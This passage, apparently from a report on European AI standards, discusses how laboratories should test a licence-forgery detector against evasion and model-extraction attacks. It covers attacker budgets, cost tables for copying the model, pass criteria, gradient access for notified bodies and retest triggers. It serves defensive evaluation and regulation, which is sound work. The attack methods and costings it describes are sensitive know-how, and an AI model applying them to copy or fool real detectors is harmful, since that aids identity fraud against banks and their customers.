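| Element | Extraction requirement (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Target | The same release behind its web interface, with every option, usage limit and query detector switched on |
| Attacker's goal | A copy that halves the disagreement between the detector and a model trained without its answers |
| Attacker's knowledge | Black-box, but the attacker knows how the defences work and may start from a public model |
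| Attacker's budget | Up to 100,000 queries from any number of accounts, all charged at a price list in the standard |
| Procedure | Two named extraction methods, one with randomly chosen queries and one that chooses queries in light of earlier answers; five working days of adaptive attack; five copies at each of several query counts |
| Metric | The lowest cost at which the best copy reaches the goal, measured on 5,000 images that the attacker never submitted |
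| Acceptance criterion | No copy reaches the goal for less than €40,000 |

The goal uses a baseline because competent models agree on most licences anyway. If the baseline model agrees with the detector on 85% of images, the copy has to reach 92.5%, which is halfway from the baseline to full agreement. Half is an arbitrary fraction, and a committee could choose a better one by finding the fidelity at which forgeries prepared on a copy start to pass noticeably more often than forgeries prepared on the baseline model. The laboratory counts the best of the five copies because an attacker can also pick the best copy, by setting aside some of the detector's answers to compare them.

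A yes-or-no test works badly for copying attacks. Every answer that is useful to an honest customer is also a training example for a copier, so a persistent attacker can copy almost any useful detector to some extent. The laboratory's result, "copied" or "not copied", then depends mainly on when it stopped the attack. The cost of copying is more informative because suppliers can raise it and an attacker has to weigh it against the gain.

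Suppose the attacker reaches the goal with 50,000 queries if the interface returns probabilities, and with 100,000 if it returns only labels. The price list might then give these totals:

| Item | Probabilities, 50,000 queries | Labels, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Query fees, €0.05 each | €2,500 | €5,000 |
| Licence pictures, €0.40 each | €20,000 | €40,000 |
| Accounts, €20 per 1,000 queries | €1,000 | €2,000 |
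| Training the copies | €500 | €1,000 |
| Total | €24,000 | €48,000 |

The €40,000 limit is what a copy of the detector would be worth to a forger if it helped them open 20 more accounts, each worth €2,000. The detector fails when it returns probabilities and passes when it returns only labels. A yes-or-no test with a large query budget would have failed both versions.

Most of this cost is for pictures, whose price the supplier does not control. A rival that already holds plenty of licence photographs would pay only €8,000 for the copy made from labels, and it might save far more than €40,000 by not having to build its own detector. Charging five cents per answer is unlikely to deter such a rival on its own, so the supplier would have to rely on contracts and on closing accounts. Because the cost of copying depends on what the attacker already has, the requirement should specify which attacker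 it is meant to stop.

The effort measured in an attack test is only an upper limit on what a cleverer attacker would need. Until a standards committee knows how well existing products resist attack, it could require suppliers to publish the measured effort without setting a pass mark.

### Four ways to set the criterion

Suppose the laboratory finds that 8% of computed forgeries get through. Whether that is good enough depends on the type of criterion.

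| Criterion | Rule applied to the detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | At most 10% may get through | Pass |
| Reference model | No more may get through than with a public reference detector, which lets 6% through | Fail |
| Attacker's cost | A successful alteration must cost more than the €2,000 it brings in; it costs €50 | Fail |
| Justified residual risk | The supplier shows that later checks stop four in five, which leaves 1.6% | Pass |

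Biometric certifiers use fixed pass/fail thresholds, so suppliers know in advance what they have to achieve and buyers can compare products. But a threshold that suits a bank may be far too lax for a border post, so a committee needs a separate one for each use.

Comparing a model with a reference model suits researchers, who mostly want to know whether one method beats another. Bunzel argues for using a reference to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is made robust, since an accuracy of 84% on ordinary pictures could reflect a loss of two points or ten. The comparison also adjusts for difficulty, because a hard set of licences lowers both scores. But beating a poor reference proves little, and the committee has to replace the reference as products improve.

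Evaluators of smart cards and similar products decide pass or fail by the effort an attack requires, measured as attack potential. This suits extraction, where more effort gradually produces a better copy of the model, but it suits digital evasion less well because published code makes almost every classifier easy to attack.

Justified residual risk has the most support in European work on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) starts from the principle that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and aims at "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation". *Lost in Vagueness* also recommends that tolerances depend on the setting, such as lower tolerances for clinical decisions, and that domain-specific standards narrow the provider's choice.

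Arguments about residual risk are best made before the test. If the bank's other checks stop four in five forgeries, a committee can account for that when it chooses the 10% limit. It should also ask whether the checks stop a forger who uses a real person's details. If a supplier can make the same argument after scoring 18%, no result counts as a failure. The illustrations therefore derive a fixed limit for evasion from the harm, and use the attacker's cost for extraction.

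### Tuning to the test

Publishing the list of mandatory attacks makes it easier for suppliers to tune a detector to those attacks, but keeping the list secret would stop suppliers from preparing for the test and outsiders from checking it.

The adaptive attack is the main safeguard, because the laboratory designs it only after the supplier has finalised the release. *Obfuscated Gradients* compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. Test data stop being a fair test once a developer has used the results to adjust the model, and the same applies to the attack. If a supplier fails, patches the weakness the laboratory found and returns, the laboratory therefore needs fresh licences and a new attack.

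Repeated attempts also make the result less reliable. A detector whose true rate is exactly 10% has about a 5% chance of passing one test. If the supplier submits it unchanged five times, with new licences each time, its chance of passing at least once is more than one in five. A standard can prevent this by requiring suppliers to disclose earlier failures, or by pooling the results for the same release.

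A committee can also pick the wrong attacks for its mandatory list if it judges them by their performance at default settings. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) compared two black-box attacks, HSJA and BAGS. HSJA performed better at default settings, but BAGS often overtook it once both had adapted to the defence, especially against defences that react to suspicious queries.

### Thresholds that age

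In late 2020, a pass mark of 70% robust accuracy would have excluded every model on RobustBench's main leaderboard, but the current leader would pass. Attacks also improve, so a model that passes against older attacks may fail against newer ones.

*Lost in Vagueness* proposes a dynamic repository of methods and benchmarks, where providers can suggest new techniques and share what they have learned. This would help laboratories find recent attacks. However, a supplier could ignore the suggested techniques until a committee made them mandatory.

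The formula for *p* can stay in the standard, while the budgets and the price list go in a dated annex with the attack list. A certificate would then show that the detector passed under the 2027 annex, so buyers in 2029 could see that the test used an annex two editions old. Suppliers may object that the requirements keep changing, but they would at least know which edition applied when they submitted a product.

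### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A stronger objection is that a demanding evasion test could make products worse for honest users. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews two explanations for how this could happen. The first is that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict on some kinds of data. The second is that models rely on features that predict the right answer but are easy to change. For example, the fine grain of the printing might be a very good clue that a licence is forged, but an attacker could alter it by changing the image by only a few brightness levels. Adversarial training teaches the detector to ignore the grain, so it misses some unaltered forgeries that it used to catch.

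*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies models that work out where a photograph was taken by finding the closest match in a collection. After three rounds of plain adversarial training, one model's best match was right 9.5 percentage points less often on unaltered photographs, and another's 6.9 points less often. The table compares plain training with the paper's own method, ARAFT, for a permitted drop of five points.

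| Model | Training method | Correct under attack | Loss on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | Plain | 0% (no robust version within the cap) | 0 points |
| SuperVLAD | ARAFT | 47.3% | 4.6 points |
| BoQ | Plain | 0% (no robust version within the cap) | 0 points |
| BoQ | ARAFT | 55.3% | 4.7 points |

Without the cap, plain training eventually overtakes ARAFT in robust accuracy, reaching 56.1% on SuperVLAD and 58.3% on BoQ. A test of robust accuracy alone would therefore favour plain training, even though it overtakes ARAFT only after losing more than 14 points on SuperVLAD and about 13 on BoQ.

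The size of the loss varies widely. In Bunzel's comparison of robust models with matched ordinary ones, the average loss was 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 models under a mild ℓ2 budget and 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 models, many of which were only approximately matched. Only two of the robust models were more accurate than their match, each by about 0.4 points. Developers can sometimes improve accuracy both with and without an attack. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness*, giving unaltered pictures more weight in training raised the small network's accuracy both without an attack and under an attack of 8 levels. On a larger network, the same change raised ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy at 8 levels by 1.6 points.

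Whether the loss is worth it depends on how many attackers there are. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 genuine licences a year and each wrong rejection costs €10 in staff time. If robust training makes the detector reject another 5% of them, the bank pays €50,000 a year. If the same training cuts the share of computed forgeries that get through from 30% to 10%, it stops another 40 of the 200 expected each year and saves €200,000. With 20 such forgeries a year, it would save only €20,000, and the bank would be better off with the ordinary detector and a stricter check elsewhere.

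The evasion requirement limits rejections of genuine licences as well as successful forgeries, so a supplier cannot pass the attack test by turning honest customers away. If a system rejects at most 47 of 2,000 genuine licences, the result supports a true rejection rate below 3% with 95% confidence.

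## Who runs the tests, with what access, and when they are repeated

Any outsider can count the licences a detector rejects, but a white-box attack requires the detector's parameters, which few suppliers share willingly. The AI Act seldom requires them to, because it lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products.

### Routes through the AI Act

Article 43 of the AI Act prescribes "internal control" for most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring. Under this procedure, the provider checks its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows Article 43 as it stands after the July amendments.

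Providers of systems for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's "common specifications". Otherwise, a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state, must assess the system. A face check that only confirms that an applicant matches their licence is in none of the three categories, although fraudsters often attack such checks.

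For these biometric systems, citing a standard therefore creates a presumption of conformity and also lets the provider do without an outside assessor. If the standard also lets the provider choose the attack and the pass mark, no independent party has to review either before the product goes on sale.

AI in medical devices and some other regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not in itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers who apply harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, but the standards or common specifications they apply must also cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

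| Route | Example | Who chooses the attacks | Who sees the results before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control | Credit scoring | Provider | Provider |
| Notified body | Emotion recognition, where the provider has applied only part of a standard | Provider, though the notified body can demand or run more tests | Provider and notified body |
| Product law | A medical device that needs a notified body | Manufacturer, though the notified body can demand or run more tests | Manufacturer and notified body |

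Authorities can ask for the technical documentation, which must contain enough information to assess compliance. Buyers don't get the full attack report through any of these routes. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

### How much a restricted tester misses

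Croce and Hein's results for four defended image classifiers give a rough idea of how much a tester can overstate robustness without access to the model's parameters. Compared with the full set of four attacks, a tester who saw only scores and ran only Square Attack would have overstated robust accuracy by 9.1 percentage points for adversarial training, 22.5 for feature scattering, 7.8 for neural level sets and 1.9 for k-winners-take-all. More queries or restarts would have closed some of the gap. Testers who see only labels have even less information.

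A single stricter pass mark for restricted tests would be unfair to some suppliers and too generous to others, because the amount by which these tests overstated robustness varied more than tenfold across just four models. A tester who has the parameters still has to run attacks that don't use gradients, since gradient masking can defeat those that do.

An extraction attacker works from outside, so a laboratory can test for extraction through the ordinary interface, provided that it knows how the defences work and can lift the daily limits for part of the test. The laboratory needs the model's true parameters only to score an attack that tries to recover them, and the provider can make that comparison itself under supervision.

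### What the law lets a notified body see

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, part of its online copy of the Act, a notified body gets access in stages:

- It can have full access to the training, validation and test data where its work requires this, if necessary through a remote connection.
- It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
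- It can have the model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, "after all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted" and have proved insufficient.

An evasion test needs the model's parameters from the start, but the law allows access to them only as a last resort. A notified body could argue that other means are bound to be insufficient because no black-box test can replace a worst-case attack. The provider could reply that the body has to try those means first. A harmonised standard that required a white-box test would make the notified body's argument much easier to win.

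The notified body can use its power to demand more tests to choose a white-box attack and have the provider run it on the provider's own computers. It can then submit the altered inputs to the product on sale and confirm that they work. Because this checks only the adversarial examples the provider hands over, it doesn't reveal whether the provider ran the attack half-heartedly, so someone from the notified body should watch the run or control the code.

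With access to the training data, the notified body could also train substitute models and transfer attacks from them to the product. In the Gmail experiments, attacks transferred from enough substitutes worked nearly as well as a white-box attack until Google began scrambling the classifier's input. A weak result from substitutes would therefore prove little about a product with such a defence.

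Providers have good reason to worry about handing over a model, because the file could leak and the laboratory may also work for their competitors. To keep the file on site, the tester could work on a locked computer at the provider's premises, or the provider could host the model and return gradients on request.

Gradients reveal a lot about a model, however. For the logistic regression with weights (2, −1) and intercept 0.5, the gradient of the log-odds equals the weights. An attacker who sees both the gradient and the probability can recover the whole model with one query, whereas an attacker who sees only probabilities needs three. At least for small models, a gradient interface therefore needs the same contracts, logs and access controls as the model file.

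A provider that bought its model may not have the parameters to share. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and its supplier that specifies the technical access the provider needs to comply. The July amendments added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider should settle the terms of white-box testing in that agreement, because it will have little bargaining power once it has built a product around the model.

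### Which laboratories are competent

ISO/IEC 17025 is the general standard for the competence of testing laboratories. To accredit a laboratory under it, an accreditation body checks, among other things, the laboratory's staff, equipment, impartiality and records, and whether it has validated its methods and can estimate the uncertainty of its results. Accreditation covers only a stated scope, so a laboratory accredited to test electrical safety cannot claim accreditation for evasion tests.

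No standard method exists for testing AI systems against attacks, so a laboratory's accreditation scope cannot cite one. A laboratory can instead seek accreditation for a procedure that it wrote and validated itself. Two accredited laboratories could then follow their own procedures correctly and reach different conclusions about the same detector.

An accredited organisation becomes a notified body only when a national authority designates it. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a testing company, to assess biometric systems under the AI Act, and that DEKRA announced it was the first organisation to be accredited for this. The announcement lists the three types of biometric system but no attack methods or pass marks.

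Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation under the AI Act could start only after further legal acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess the devices before the Act's rules for regulated products apply in August 2028. In the meantime, notified bodies approved under product laws may assess the AI in those products if authorities have already checked certain requirements on their independence and competence. These bodies have to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

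The new designation codes sort AI systems by product and technology, with separate codes for systems that process images and video, text, audio or structured data. A body designated for image systems should understand image classifiers, but the code does not show whether its staff can design an adaptive attack.

### Comparing laboratories

Laboratories usually check their competence by measuring the same item and comparing results. In many such schemes, the organiser scores each laboratory by its distance from the group's average. This works for the weight of a steel block, where errors fall on both sides of the true value. Errors in an attack test mostly understate the product's vulnerability, because a laboratory can miss adversarial examples but cannot report false ones if someone checks each one on the product.

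Suppose five laboratories attack the same detector with 1,000 forged licences, and get 78, 80, 81, 82 and 140 past it. If all 140 of the fifth laboratory's altered licences do pass the detector, that laboratory did the best work, and the other four would have certified a weak product. Scoring the laboratories against their average would make the fifth look faulty. The organiser should instead pool every confirmed success and score each laboratory by the share it found. If the five together got 150 different licences through, the fifth found 93% of them and the others between 52% and 55%.

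The laboratories could still all miss the same weakness, so the organiser could include models with known weaknesses. One might round its inputs, which would mask its gradients, and a laboratory that declared it robust would fail the exercise. Another might be small enough for a verifier to prove, for every test input, whether an evasion attack can succeed, which would give a true value for checking the laboratories' results. A simpler comparison is enough for fixed attacks. Laboratories that run the same code with the same settings should count nearly the same number of successful attacks, and a large difference suggests a fault in at least one laboratory's set-up.

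The Act requires the Commission to set up a group in which notified bodies coordinate their work on high-risk AI. That group would be well placed to organise comparisons of attack results, though the provision does not require it to.

### A report that another laboratory can use

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a repeated AI test cannot be expected to give byte-for-byte identical outputs. They define a test as reproducible if the properties it measures stay stable under controlled variation. A laboratory first fixes the random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and the software versions, then measures how much the result changes across runs and hardware. They also suggest that providers supply a container, a package holding the software environment, so that others can rerun the test.

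For an attack test, the report should record at least:

- the release, identified by a digital fingerprint of the model file, with its pre-processing, decision threshold, number format and interface settings;
- the exact version of the attack code, the loss, steps and restarts, and any changes the tester made;
- the norm, perturbation budget, passes through the model, queries, accounts and days of adaptive work;
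- the test inputs and how the laboratory chose them;
- the seeds, hardware and software libraries, and the spread of results between runs;
- the outcome for every input, including crashes and time-outs;
- the adaptive attacks that failed, and why the tester expected them to work.

How a laboratory counts crashes in the attack software can decide whether a detector passes. Suppose an attack gets 60 of 1,000 licences through but crashes on 300. If the laboratory counts the crashes as successful defences, the attack's success rate is 6% and the detector meets the illustrative limit of 8.4%. If it excludes them, the rate is 60 in 700, or 8.6%, and the detector fails. The laboratory should fix the attack and rerun it on the 300.

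A provider that chooses the seed could run the attack 20 times and report the run that found the fewest errors, and recording the seed would not prevent this. The specification should either set the seeds in advance or count an input as a failure if any run succeeds on it.

Successful attacks are easy to check. If the first laboratory keeps its altered licences, another can submit them to the same release in minutes, without repeating the search. Failed attacks are harder to confirm because the second laboratory has to search again, preferably trying something new. For extraction, if the first laboratory keeps the queries, answers and finished copies, another can recalculate fidelity without paying for the answers again. It still needs the original release for comparison, so the provider should archive that release.

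A complete report can also help someone attack the product, because it contains altered inputs that fool the model and the code that produced them. The laboratory could publish the settings, budgets and totals, and keep the altered inputs and adaptive attack code in a confidential annex for authorities and other assessors.

Small companies may describe their systems on a simplified form, which the Commission must create and notified bodies must accept. Unless the form asks for attack settings, nobody will be able to use it to repeat a test.

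### When to test again

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change qualifies. When a notified body does the assessment, the provider has to report any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether to reassess the system or add a supplement to the certificate.

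The EU AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" fits attacks poorly, because a newly published method can make a product easier to attack even if the provider has changed nothing. A notified body can run new tests during its periodic audits of a certified system. If it finds that the system no longer complies, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault. Certificates last at most four years for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and five for products regulated under other EU laws. Systems that providers assess themselves have no certificate to withdraw or renew.

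Retraining can slip through too. If a system goes on learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A provider could plan monthly updates this way, although any of them might weaken the model's resistance. An attack-test standard would therefore need triggers of its own, such as these:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Evasion and extraction |
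| New pre-processing, threshold or number format | Evasion, and extraction if the answers change |
| Probabilities instead of labels, or a new interface option | Extraction and the combined attack |
| A newly published attack | That attack, on the release now on sale |
| Theft or large-scale copying of the model | Any evasion test that assumed the attacker had no copy |
| A new use | Any test whose budget or limit no longer fits |

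Repeating the full test after every event would be expensive. The illustrative requirements include five working days of adaptive attack for evasion and five for extraction, so a supplier with monthly releases would need 120 days a year. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that providers decide in advance which changes require re-evaluation. The supplier could, for example, rerun only the fixed attacks after each retraining, and commission a full test twice a year or whenever the number of successful forgeries rises by more than a stated amount. If a short rerun takes a day, two full tests and ten short reruns would take 30 days a year.

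### Who pays

The provider pays in nearly every case. It covers its own costs under internal control, and where a notified body is involved, the provider chooses the body and applies to it. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model or integrated into very large online platforms. The office is responsible for any third-party assessment those systems need, but it must delegate the testing to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

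A laboratory that depends on providers for its income has a reason to test less thoroughly. The Act limits shopping around by requiring providers to declare that they have not lodged the same application with another notified body, and by requiring notified bodies to report refusals to the authority that supervises them. Neither rule stops a provider from first applying to the body with the most lenient reputation. Published results from laboratory comparisons would help buyers and authorities see which laboratories miss the most.

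Requiring a retest whenever a new attack is published may be unfair to the provider, who did nothing to cause it. Notified bodies could share the cost by first trying each new attack on a few reference models and asking for retests only if it finds errors that existing attacks missed.

The timetable gives some providers a reason to leave weaknesses unrepaired. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on sale when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The provider of a credit-scoring model launched before 2 December 2027 could therefore avoid the new requirements by leaving the design alone, even after someone finds a way to fool the model. Repairing the weakness would make the model subject to those requirements if it involved a significant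 redesign.
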